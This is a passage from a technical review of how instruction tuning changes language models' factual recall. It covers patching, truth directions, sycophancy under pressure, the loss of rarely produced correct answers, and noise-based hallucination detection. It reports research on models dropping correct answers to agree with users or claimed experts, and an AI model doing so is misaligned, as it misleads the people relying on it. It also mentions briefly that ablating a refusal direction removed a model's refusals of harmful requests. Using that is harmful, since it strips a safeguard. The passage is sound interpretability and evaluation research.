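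The first half of this conclusion is well supported. If tuning had rewritten the facts in a new internal code, the tuned model could not have used the base model's activations. The second half is less certain because a patch can fail for several reasons. Tuning might have changed the magnitude of the activations, so that the same fact was patched in at the wrong strength. Du and colleagues also present these results only as heat maps, without success rates, so it is hard to tell how often the reverse transfer failed or by how much.

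Laubrock's experiments suggest that base models can use tuned activations if they receive the whole set. Laubrock built hybrid models with the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other, a technique called model stitching, rather than copying one activation. One test used 300 pairs of true and false statements on diverse facts to measure sensitivity ($d'$), which is zero when a model can't distinguish true from false.

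| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Largest deviation of a hybrid from the range between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.37 | 1.60 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.78 | 1.74 | 0.08 |

The hybrids worked about equally well whichever version supplied the lower layers. In a hybrid, every position comes from the same version, whereas Du and colleagues inserted a single tuned activation among base ones. That mismatch could explain some of their failures. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't strictly conflict.

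Laubrock also found a case in which tuning corrected models' answers without adding much information. Several base models judged negated statements poorly, although a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could classify the statements as true or false almost perfectly in all of them. By the middle of the network, the difference between the base and tuned versions lay in the activations after the statement, where the model computes its reply. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models that Laubrock traced.

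The same contrast appeared when Laubrock compared activations directly, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, activations within the German texts scored 0.97 to 0.999 between versions, while those at the answer position had medians of 0.65 to 0.85. Gemma 3 changed more, with medians of about 0.8 within the text and 0.2 to 0.3 at the answer position. These scores are too high because there were so few texts, but the gap between positions is still informative. Gemma's larger change also suggests that findings from Llama and Mistral may not apply to Gemma, the family in which Jeong saw recall become less stable.

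Studies of individual attention heads also find that tuning reweights existing components rather than moving stored facts. In *Rewired or Gated?*, which used prompts containing a false statement, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version and found that tuning left the heads that retrieve answers essentially unchanged but amplified the components that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. A tuned model could therefore store a fact as securely as before and still be more likely to answer incorrectly when the user disagrees.

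### The truthfulness direction and confidence

Du and colleagues also looked for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions from base and tuned models were very similar, and a probe built from the base model's direction worked about as well on the tuned model as one built from the tuned model's own. When tested on fully tuned Llama with statements about cities, the tuned model's probe was 94.7% accurate and the base model's was 95.9% accurate.

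The base model's direction also changed the tuned model's output. Adding it to fully tuned Llama's activations switched the model's answer on "The city of Paris is in China" to "TRUE", with a probability of 0.94, exactly as the tuned model's own direction did. Across six datasets, the effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

A parallel experiment on refusals shows that this method can detect a change. Removing the tuned Llama model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%.

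Two papers limit how far the truthfulness result extends. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred better between sycophantic lying and other kinds of falsehood in base models than in chat models, so tuning changes some of the geometry of how models represent truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge correctness can change the direction a probe learns. A direction that matches before and after tuning under one prompt format might not match under another.

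Tuned models are often more confident than base models, and Du and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons could explain this. These neurons, in the last MLP block, have large weights but hardly affect the ranking of tokens. They act much like the temperature setting. Du and colleagues picked out ten in each model by their weights, and eight to ten of them were the same in the base and tuned models. They conclude that entropy neurons do not account for the difference in confidence. This comparison covers only weights, so the same neurons could still be more active in a tuned model.

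Whether higher confidence makes an answer less fragile depends on where the confidence comes from. Doubling every logit doubles the margin between "Paris" and the other answers, which makes "Paris" more probable. But it also doubles the effect of any perturbation made earlier in the network, so the answer flips just as easily as before. To make the answer harder to flip, a change must raise the logit for "Paris" relative to the others without making the model more sensitive to perturbations.

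### Facts that fine-tuning teaches

The facts in these experiments came mostly from pretraining. When fine-tuning has to teach the facts, a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) invented 10,000 people with six attributes each, so that no model could already know them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B on short biographies of all the people and on questions about half of them, then asked the models about the other half.

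The model learned the biographies and questions either in two stages, with all the biographies first, or mixed together. Llama answered 35.9% of the new questions correctly after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training. Both versions could complete the biographies, so the two-stage model had stored the facts.

In a 2026 paper with the same title, Zhang and colleagues broke down Llama's results by attribute, listed here in the order in which they appeared in each biography:

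| Attribute | Two-stage | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |

After two-stage training, recall fell sharply for attributes that came later in the biography, though blood type is easier to guess because it has only eight possible values. Probes suggested that recall fell because the model had learned a person's job after reading several sentences about that person, and its activations at that point differed from those produced by a short question. When the researchers shortened the biography to the one relevant sentence, most of the difference disappeared. Mixed training produced similar activations in both formats.

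Patching can sometimes let a model retrieve a fact it otherwise fails to recall. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained Pythia-410M on statements of facts about countries, then tested it with a different prompt format, and the model generated none of the answers. Copying in the final position's activation from a prompt in the original format raised the share of answers it generated to about 95%. An activation from a prompt about a different fact worked almost equally well, so the fact was already in the model and the patch supplied a way to retrieve it.

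*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports a weaker version of the effect. Llama-3.2-3B had learned new facts through fine-tuning but could rarely combine them with others. Moving the model's own activation for the subject to another layer raised its score from 0.126 to 0.404. An irrelevant activation also raised it, to 0.207, so not all of the gain came from the fact.

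A wrong answer after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. Instruction tuning follows pretraining, as in the two-stage order, but pretraining data already contain many questions and answers, so the gap is probably much smaller in ordinary models than in this artificial setting.

### Tuning on little-known facts

Earlier work showed that question-answer training can also weaken recall of facts from pretraining. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-7B on questions about well-known subjects and another on questions about obscure ones. Both sets had the same kinds of question and the same three answers (USA, soccer and actor). On new questions with other answers, the model trained on well-known subjects scored 44.5% and the other scored 37.4%.

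Their explanation is that obscure questions teach the model to guess. If it barely knows the person named in a question about occupation, it can do well in training by ignoring the name and answering "actor". Ghosal and colleagues worked this out for a transformer with a single attention layer. They define the salience $S$ of a fact as the support that the subject alone gives to the right answer, and show that the model answers wrongly when its attention to the subject falls to

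$$A_s \leq \frac{d}{S}$$

where $d$ is a constant. If $d$ is 0.6, a fact with a salience of 6 survives until attention drops to 0.1, while one with a salience of 1.5 fails at 0.4. A fall in attention from 0.5 to 0.3 would then flip only the weaker fact.

In the same simplified model, each training step on a fact shifts attention for every subject that appears with that kind of question. Attention moves toward the subject if the subject helps predict the answer more than the question's wording does, and away from it otherwise. Training on obscure facts can therefore suppress other stored facts.

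Among the larger models, the one trained on obscure subjects attended less to the names in the test questions, as the theory predicts. It scored about the same as the other model on the most popular fifth of the test questions but worse on less popular ones. The effect also appeared on MMLU history questions, where Mistral-7B scored 68.7% after training on the half of the data it had already learned best and 59.4% after training on the other half.

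Ghosal and colleagues' explanation is the closest link here between tuning and fragility, because it predicts which facts a small shift in attention will flip. If they are right, a well-known fact such as the capital of France would be among the last to flip. But they measured accuracy after changing the weights, and did not test whether perturbing the attention of a finished model flips its weaker facts first.

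### Whether recall concentrated in a few heads is fragile

Mixed training made recall more reliable across formats, but it also made recall depend on a small set of weights. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly the biographies and the questions had changed each weight. They called a weight shared if it ranked among the 100 million most affected by both. Shared weights made up less than 2% of each model. Resetting them to their values before fine-tuning cut the mixed-trained Llama's accuracy from 74.7% to 8.7%, while the two-stage model's accuracy fell only from 35.9% to 29.2%. Resetting the same number of random weights barely changed accuracy.

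The effect was much weaker in Pythia, where the same reset lowered the mixed-trained model's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points and the two-stage model's by 1.8. The two versions also differed less in a second test on Llama. Zhang and colleagues transplanted less than 0.2% of each version's fine-tuned weights into the original model, and this recovered over 90% of that version's accuracy. When they reset the shared weights first, both versions lost about five sixths of the recovered accuracy.

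To locate the shared weights, they treated each of the four matrices in an attention head as a separate unit. In the mixed-trained Llama, the top 10% of units held more than 60% of the shared attention weights, and resetting those units reduced recall by over 90%. Those units were not enough to restore recall by themselves. Even with 60% of all units in place, the model regained only a little over 80% of its accuracy.

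The 90% drop does not show that recall was fragile under small perturbations. The people were invented, so resetting a weight erases what the model had learned about them. Resetting weights is also a large change to the weights, not a slight change to the activations. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on mixed-trained models, so it can't show whether greater concentration means greater fragility.

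In principle, the answer depends on the perturbation. Suppose "Paris" leads by 2.0, and that attention heads contribute 4.0 to this lead:

| | One head adds 4.0 | Ten heads add 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Lead after removing one of these heads | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| Lead after weakening all of them by 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Typical shift if each contribution varies independently by 25% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Concentrating an answer's contributions in fewer heads makes it more vulnerable to the loss of a critical head and to independent noise proportional to each contribution, but no more vulnerable to a uniform weakening. However, removing heads at random is ten times less likely to remove the critical one.

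*Rewired or Gated?* comes closer to a real comparison because it suppressed five heads in both base and tuned models, choosing those that most favored the stored answer. Its prompts stated a false fact and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the rise as a share of the prompts on which the model had not followed the false statement before suppression.

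| Model | Followed the false statement | Rise after suppressing the heads | Rise as a share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 67.5% | 8 points | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 26.3% | 4 points | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, base | 64.5% | 20 points | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, tuned | 22.0% | 15 points | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B, base | 87.0% | 10 points | 77% |
| Gemma-3-4B, tuned | 36.9% | 25 points | 40% |

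In all three families, the tuned version depended less on these heads when the effect is measured as a share of the prompts on which the model did not already follow the false statement. Measured in percentage points, tuning made Gemma more dependent on them, but base Gemma already followed the false statement so often that its rate could rise by only 13 points. The Llama results are the weakest, because some random sets of five heads had effects as large as the chosen set. The prompts also contained a false statement that contradicted a stored fact, so these heads may matter less when the prompt contains no competing answer.

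## Whether tuned models hold facts more or less firmly

Instruction tuning leaves most stored facts where they were, so any effect on fragility probably comes from a change in the correct answer's lead over other answers or in how far a disturbance moves that lead. Larger comparisons of base and tuned models give mixed results. In one model with 32 billion weights, tuning barely changed how much activation noise the model could tolerate. Tuning usually made large models more robust to misleading pressure in the prompt, but it sometimes made small models much less robust. In two Gemma models, tuning made many correct answers rare in the output even without a disturbance.

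### Noise at four stages of training

Among these comparisons, only the one by Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the model's activations. They tested Olmo3.1-32B, an open model, at four stages: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured tolerance with the easy task they had used to compare model families. The model was given two sentences, one of them disturbed, and had to pick, for example, the sentence about animals rather than the one about cities. They defined tolerance as the last strength they tested before accuracy first fell below 95%.

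| Training stage | Gaussian noise tolerated ($\sigma$) | Dropout rate tolerated | Relative change from that dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1.33 |
| Preference optimization | 0.08 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.08 | 0.66 | 1.39 |

The noise limits are nearly identical, and the difference between 0.07 and 0.08 may be a single step on the scale of strengths. Dropout is the fairer comparison because its relative change does not depend on the size of the activations. Under dropout, the base model tolerated a relative change 15% to 20% larger than the later stages. Tuning therefore did not make this model more robust to noise and may have made it slightly less robust.

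The task required no stored facts, since the answer was in the prompt. The model could have answered from the undisturbed sentence alone, because if that sentence was about cities, the other had to be about animals. Factual recall might fail at much lower noise levels, and tuning might affect recall differently.

In the same study, preference optimization made the model less likely to answer "Yes" when asked whether a sentence had been disturbed. But the model also said "Yes" less often to questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, and its answers to questions where "Yes" was correct did not change. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that training had made the model more reluctant to say "Yes" when uncertain, rather than less sensitive to the disturbance.

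### Truth margin and sensitivity to pressure

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated these two effects in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights. Factual sycophancy means giving up a correct answer under social pressure. They applied this pressure through the prompt, for instance by stating that an expert favored the wrong answer.

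The models chose between a true answer $a$ and a plausible false one $b$, presented as lettered options in both orders. De Marez and colleagues kept only questions on which the model preferred the truth without pressure and gave the right answer in at least one of 20 free-form attempts. Most of the facts that remained were well known to the models, with a median of 19 correct attempts. The score was

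$$S = \log P(a) - \log P(b)$$

Its value on a neutral prompt, $S_0$, is the truth margin. If $S_t$ is the value under a type of pressure $t$, the shift is $\Delta S_t = S_t - S_0$, and the answer flips when

$$-\Delta S_t > S_0 > 0$$

This is the usual condition for a flip, with only one rival. The difference between a tuned model and its base version under pressure then splits into two parts:

$$S_t^{\text{tuned}} - S_t^{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(S_0^{\text{tuned}} - S_0^{\text{base}})}_{\text{truth margin}} + \underbrace{(\Delta S_t^{\text{tuned}} - \Delta S_t^{\text{base}})}_{\text{sensitivity}}$$

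Suppose the base model has a margin of 2, which pressure lowers by 3, and the tuned model has a margin of 9, which pressure lowers by 6. The base model ends at −1 and flips, while the tuned model ends at 3 and keeps its answer. Tuning added 7 to the margin but also made pressure lower it by 3 more, so a model can move further under pressure and still be harder to flip.

When an expert endorsed the wrong answer, 55% of answers flipped. When a user endorsed it, 47% flipped if the user was very sure and 17% if the user was very unsure. Fewer than 1% flipped when the prompt gave only social context, such as the user's claim to be a professor, and endorsed no answer.

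On questions where both the tuned and untuned models initially preferred the truth, tuning cut the overall flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. Tuning raised the truth margin by a median of 10.75 logits, but the sensitivity term was −2.67, meaning tuned models typically moved further toward the false answer when perturbed.

Both figures partly reflect the larger logit scale of tuned models, which doesn't prevent flips by itself. Truth margins were spread 3.9 times as widely in tuned models as in base models, so De Marez and colleagues also divided each model's scores by the standard deviation of its own margins. After this adjustment, tuning still increased the truth margin by an average of 1.10 standard deviations, but the average difference in sensitivity to pressure shrank to 0.15 in favor of the tuned models and was indistinguishable from zero.

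The rescaled gain is probably also the better guide to how well a model withstands perturbations inside the network. The truth margin exists before any disturbance, so a real increase in it should also help against internal perturbations. The sensitivity term is specific to social pressure and might not apply to internal perturbations.

As with other disturbances, the number of flips depended on how many answers were nearly tied rather than on the typical margin. When the prompt offered a bribe for the wrong answer, the median score under pressure was 7.19 logits higher in the tuned models, but the flip rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Tuning prevented 327 flips that occurred in the base models but introduced 301 new ones.

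*Decoding-Level Taboo* provides a separate, rougher measure of margins. Each time its software banned a model's most likely tokens at the start of a word, it recorded how much less probable the replacement was. When only the top token is banned, the replacement is the runner-up, so this gap is the margin, expressed in bits. The average gap was larger in the tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, but not in Llama-3. The comparison isn't exact because the models were writing different texts, and a larger logit scale would also widen the gap. The results suggest that larger margins are common after tuning but not guaranteed.

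### Small models and large models

In the sycophancy study, tuning made models more robust overall, but the effect reversed among smaller models. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their tuned versions, using the kind of pressure that flipped each model's answers most. The tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion weights or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B.

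In models with fewer than 7 billion weights, the increases in worst flip rate after tuning were also much larger than the decreases, with a median of 42 percentage points compared with 9.

Part of the reason is that small tuned models gained less margin. Those with up to 2 billion weights also became more sensitive to pressure, even after correction for scale. The two parts of the score then changed differently as models grew. These are the median changes, in logits, from a small to a large model of the same family, where a positive number means more robust:

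| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Sensitivity term | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Score under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

When De Marez and colleagues simulated base and tuned models with the same average margin and sensitivity, the share of variation explained by the reversal fell by about 80%, so margin and sensitivity account for most of the reversal.

The models that Jeong perturbed had 2 to 3 billion weights, a size at which tuning could help or harm. In the sycophancy study, Gemma 2 was one of only two families in which the effect of tuning switched once, from harmful in small models to helpful in large ones. That fits the direction of Jeong's result for Gemma-2-2B. But in Jeong's test, formatting tokens replaced "Paris" in the tuned Gemma model's output, and a choice between two lettered options can't detect that kind of failure.

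The evidence for the reversal comes from many models, but the paired comparison used only 87 distinct questions. The drop in the overall flip rate is robust to resampling the questions but not to resampling the pairs of models, because whether the rate falls or rises depends on model size.

### Correct answers that become rare

Tuning can also make a model worse at recall when nothing is perturbed, which Khalil and Mourad call the instruction tax. In their competition results, the base version of Gemma-3-27B scored 0.684 and the tuned version 0.568, but the two versions used different interfaces and procedures. When they ran both through the same system, 0.085 of the 0.116 gap remained, so most of the gap came from the weights.

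Khalil and Mourad compared the versions more directly in a smaller test. They asked for the areas of 100 places with prompts such as "The total area of Vygozero is" (Vygozero is a lake) and counted any number within 5% of the true area as right. They sampled 8 to 12 answers to each question, then calculated the vote, which is the share of questions on which the most frequent answer was right, and the ceiling, which is the share on which the right answer appeared at least once.

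| Model | Vote, base | Vote, tuned | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned | Cost of tuned weights on the full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |

The votes in the table come from completion prompts for both versions. The tuned ceilings come from the chat interface, where Gemma-3-27B had almost the same vote, 0.59. Khalil and Mourad reported the vote for each version's best wording, which they chose using the same 100 questions, so all the votes are slightly too high. With so few questions, the small gaps in the last two rows could be due to chance.

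Khalil and Mourad interpret the fall in the ceiling as a sign that the tuned Gemma-3 models forgot facts. It is safer to say that the correct answers became rare. An answer with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ samples with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

so an answer with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples about 60% of the time.

A rare answer is a different problem from one that leads but is easily displaced. In this invented example, each answer counts as a single choice:

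| | Secure | Easily displaced | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 90% | 40% | 3% |
| Probability of its strongest rival | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Lead of the right answer, in logits | 3.8 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| Chance of appearing in ten samples | over 99% | 99% | 26% |

With greedy decoding, a model would get the first two right and the third wrong. A tiny perturbation could make the second answer wrong, but correcting the third would take a shift of more than 3 logits. The instruction tax in Gemma-3 mostly resembles the third case. Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Nemo are closer to the second, since they still produced nearly as many of the right answers but chose them less often.

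Tuned models often have sharper distributions, which alone can lower the ceiling. If the right answer trails its only rival by 1 logit, it has a probability of 27% and will almost certainly appear in ten samples. If tuning multiplies all the logits by 3.9, the probability falls to 2%, and the answer appears in ten samples only 18% of the time. But the ranking stays the same in this example, so sharpening can't easily explain why Gemma-3-27B's vote fell from 0.88 to 0.58. On many questions, a wrong answer must have moved ahead of the right one.

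Tuning may hardly reduce recall of very well-known facts. On the full task, where the procedures also differed, base Gemma-3-27B beat the tuned version by 0.203 on areas but by only 0.012 on which countries share a border. The effect on recalling the capital of France is probably closer to the effect on borders.

The tax also complicates comparisons of fragility. A test limited to facts that both versions get right excludes those that the tuned model now rarely recalls. If the remaining facts are the ones the tuned model knows best, it will look more robust than it is across everything the base model could recall. The main comparison by De Marez and colleagues has this limitation because it includes only questions on which both versions preferred the truth.

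### Misspelled questions and forbidden words

Two further studies changed the prompt and reached opposite conclusions. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 models with 1 to 14 billion weights and found the tuned ones more resilient. This result provides little evidence about recall because the test measured how well the models followed instructions. They replaced a rule such as "no commas" with "no semicolons" and checked whether the output obeyed it.

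Their results on the general-knowledge test MMLU are more relevant. In one version, they added typing errors to half the words in each question. In another, they replaced the right answer with "None of these", which then became the correct choice. The losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Typing errors, base | Typing errors, tuned | "None of these", base | "None of these", tuned |
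|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 6.6 | 52.0 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 58.0 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.4 | 5.7 | 40.0 | 39.4 |

Typing errors hurt the tuned model less than the base model in two of the four pairs and more in the other two. Kodavali and Singh found the same split when they doubled or removed letters. MMLU scores typically varied by 0.5 to 1 point when they regenerated the errors with different random seeds, so only the Gemma-7B gap is clearly larger than chance. In that pair, the base model was more stable.

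When "None of these" was the correct option, the tuned version lost less accuracy in every pair. But seven of the eight models fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so they were evidently avoiding the phrase. A model could recall the fact and still not choose that option.

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, by contrast, tuned models lost 17% to 48% of their thoroughness score, as judged by GPT-4o, when given written instructions to avoid certain tokens, such as commas. The instructions had little consistent effect on base models. The software did not block any tokens.

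In 192 pairs of answers from three tuned models, the restricted answers kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. The models could still produce most of the content if they wrote an unrestricted answer first and then rewrote it to obey the ban. Llama-3.1-8B kept 49% of the original length when it obeyed the ban from the start and 96% when it rewrote, and Mistral-7B went from 52% to 91%. Qwen2.5-7B recovered less, going from 13% to 59%. The ban mostly changed the planned length of the answers, and the models could still recall the facts.

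The base models' scores also had less room to fall. Their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. Even with the bans, the tuned versions of Llama and Mistral scored higher than their base versions, and only the tuned Qwen scored lower. These scores are only roughly comparable because the judge rated each model's answers in separate comparisons. A base model might also ignore a written ban, in which case its score would not fall.

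### How size, task and prompt format matter

Size explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. *Decoding-Level Taboo* found that the advantage of tuned models on math problems appeared only above a certain size. These are the percentages of previously correct answers that Qwen2.5 models still got right when the software banned the top token at the start of each word:

| Weights | Base | Tuned |
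|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6 | 6 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 48 |
| 32 billion | 59 | 93 |
| 72 billion | 39 | 85 |

Llama-3 later showed the same pattern. Tuning made no real difference at 8 billion weights, but at 70 billion it raised the share of accuracy that survived the perturbations from 36% to 75%. This resembles the reversal in the sycophancy study, though here tuning merely failed to help the small models.

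With written bans, by contrast, size did not help. The tuned Llama model with 70 billion weights lost 34.7% of its thoroughness, compared with 25.9% for the one with 8 billion. The training recipe must matter too, since Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-27B are about equally large but only the newer model had a large instruction tax.

The difference in task could explain why banning tokens in software favored the tuned models while a written ban hurt them. The prompt didn't mention the software ban, so the model had to find another way to continue a calculation it had already begun. The written ban was in the prompt from the start, so it could affect how long an answer the model planned. A tuned model could easily be good at recovering when a token is blocked and bad at planning a full answer around a restriction. Both abilities differ from recalling a fact, and on trivia questions the software ban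 affected base and tuned models about equally.

The format of the prompt may matter most. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" as plain text, without chat templates, and counted how often they answered from memory. Averaged over six kinds of fact, tuning lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. It raised the share by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 5.0 points in the version tuned for reasoning. The effect did not change consistently with model size in any of them. Users often want models to follow the prompt, so these shifts partly reflect what the developers trained the models to do.

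Rewording the question had a far larger effect than tuning. The tuned Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt ended with the question. It gave the memorized capital 71% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence ("The capital of Poland is"), and 95% of the time when that sentence began with "Of course". The false statement was the same in all three cases. Base models were also sensitive to wording, with a range of 71.5 points for the base Qwen3-14B.

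This could explain an apparent contradiction with *Rewired or Gated?*, in which tuning made Llama, Qwen and Gemma models much less likely to follow a false statement. Its prompts ended with an unfinished sentence, and the tuned Qwen3-14B usually answered from memory when prompted that way. A study that used only questions might have found the opposite.

No prompt format is neutral between the base and tuned versions of a model. Fouilhé and colleagues used plain text throughout. De Marez and colleagues adapted the prompt for models with a chat template, so part of the gain in truth margin could come from the format. Khalil and Mourad tested the tuned models both ways, and on the area questions the format changed the vote by at most 0.05. The loss in Gemma-3 is therefore among the better-supported effects of tuning itself, although it concerns which answers a model produces, not how easily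 a small perturbation changes them.

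## What fragility predicts and how training can reduce it

If fragile answers also tended to be wrong, software could flag doubtful answers without having the correct ones for comparison. Fastowski and colleagues calculated the Factual Robustness Score only for answers already correct, so it can't test this idea. Other studies find that internal noise changes wrong answers more than right ones, but on factual questions, sensitivity to noise adds little information beyond the model's output probabilities. Training can make answers harder to flip, but the most direct method does this for wrong answers as well as right ones.

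### Detecting errors by adding noise

Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination. A common way to detect one is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, disturb the model's activations as well:

1. Draw a random vector whose entries lie between 0 and a small maximum, such as 0.07.
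2. Add this vector to the MLP activations in roughly the top third of the layers, at every token of the answer.
3. Sample an answer at temperature 0.5.
4. Repeat this ten times with new vectors and compare the final answers.

Every chosen layer receives the same noise vector, because independent noise in different layers could partly cancel out in the residual stream. The signal is the entropy of the answers, calculated with the formula from the Factual Robustness Score but using the share of runs that gave each answer in place of a token's probability. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, while seven answers of "Paris" and three of "Lyon" have an entropy of 0.27.

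Liu and colleagues measured detection by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. They compared sampling alone with sampling plus noise on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on the trivia questions of TriviaQA:

| Model | Math, sampling only | Math, with noise | Trivia, sampling only | Trivia, with noise |
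|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 51.4 | 57.1 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.5 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.9 | 72.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 78.5 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.6 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2 | 79.3 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

All six models are instruction-tuned. Noise improved detection by 2 to 7 points on math but by at most 2 on trivia, which is much closer to factual recall. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise can accumulate over the many steps of a worked solution, whereas a trivia answer is short.

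The clearest evidence that wrong answers are more fragile comes from a test of Llama-2-7B on math problems. Liu and colleagues turned off random sampling so that only the noise could change the answers, and wrong answers still varied more than right ones. Variation under noise correlated with variation under ordinary sampling at 0.58, so the two signals overlap only partly. With sampling turned back on, the model solved 24.1% of the problems with noise and 23.6% without, so the noise did not reduce accuracy.

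On trivia, changing the uncertainty measure helped more than adding noise did. Predictive entropy, which measures uncertainty from token probabilities, scored 79.3 for Llama-2-7B without noise, about 5 points above the answer entropy in the table. Adding noise raised it only to 79.9.

### Pushing the chosen token out of first place

Random noise rarely points in the direction that would change a particular answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) search for that direction in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) later used their method as a baseline for models that accept images. According to that paper, the method assumes that the internal states behind correct predictions should resist small interventions, while those behind incorrect predictions should shift easily.

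For each token $t$ of an answer, the method takes the final activation $h$, from which the model computes its logits. It then finds the direction in which the probability of $t$ falls fastest. If $w_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, that direction is

$$\nabla_h(-\ln p_t) = \sum_v p_v w_v - w_t$$

The direction points away from the vector of the chosen token and toward the weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The software moves $h$ along this direction in five equal steps, up to a distance of 20, and recomputes the logits after each step.

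From these runs, it calculates several kinds of features:

- the probability, entropy and margin before any perturbation
- the distance at which another token takes the lead
- the average and the extremes of the token's probability over the five steps
- the difference between the original and perturbed distributions, measured for example by KL divergence

A small neural network learns from these features to predict whether the whole answer is correct. It trains on questions with known answers, and the language model itself does not change.

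Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested the method on four instruction-tuned models, using the MMLU questions both as multiple choice and in open-ended form. This table compares its AUROC with that of the better of two earlier methods, LitCab and calibration tuning:

| Model | Multiple choice, earlier method | Multiple choice, new method | Open-ended, earlier method | Open-ended, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
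| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 77.1 | 70.9 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 81.6 | 69.3 | 66.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.2 | 83.3 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.2 | 82.8 | 62.3 | 66.4 |

The method also improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If answers given 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, the calibration error for that group is 10 percentage points. Across all the tests, including a harder version of MMLU, the method's average calibration error was about 55% lower than that of the strongest earlier method. It was also 5 percentage points more accurate at judging whether answers were right or wrong.

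These gains don't show that the perturbation itself helps. Entropy before any perturbation was among the most informative features, and no baseline used the same classifier without the perturbation features.

There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Suppose that only "Paris" and "Lyon" compete, and that "Paris" leads by a margin of $g$. The steepest direction then runs straight from one token's vector to the other's, and the answer flips at a distance of

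$$\frac{g}{\lVert w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Lyon}} \rVert}$$

The distance to a flip is therefore the ordinary margin in different units. With thousands of tokens this relation is less exact, but the perturbation still comes after the last layer, so no later block can absorb or amplify it. The method measures how strongly the final activation favors a token and provides little information about how stable the recall pathway is before that point.

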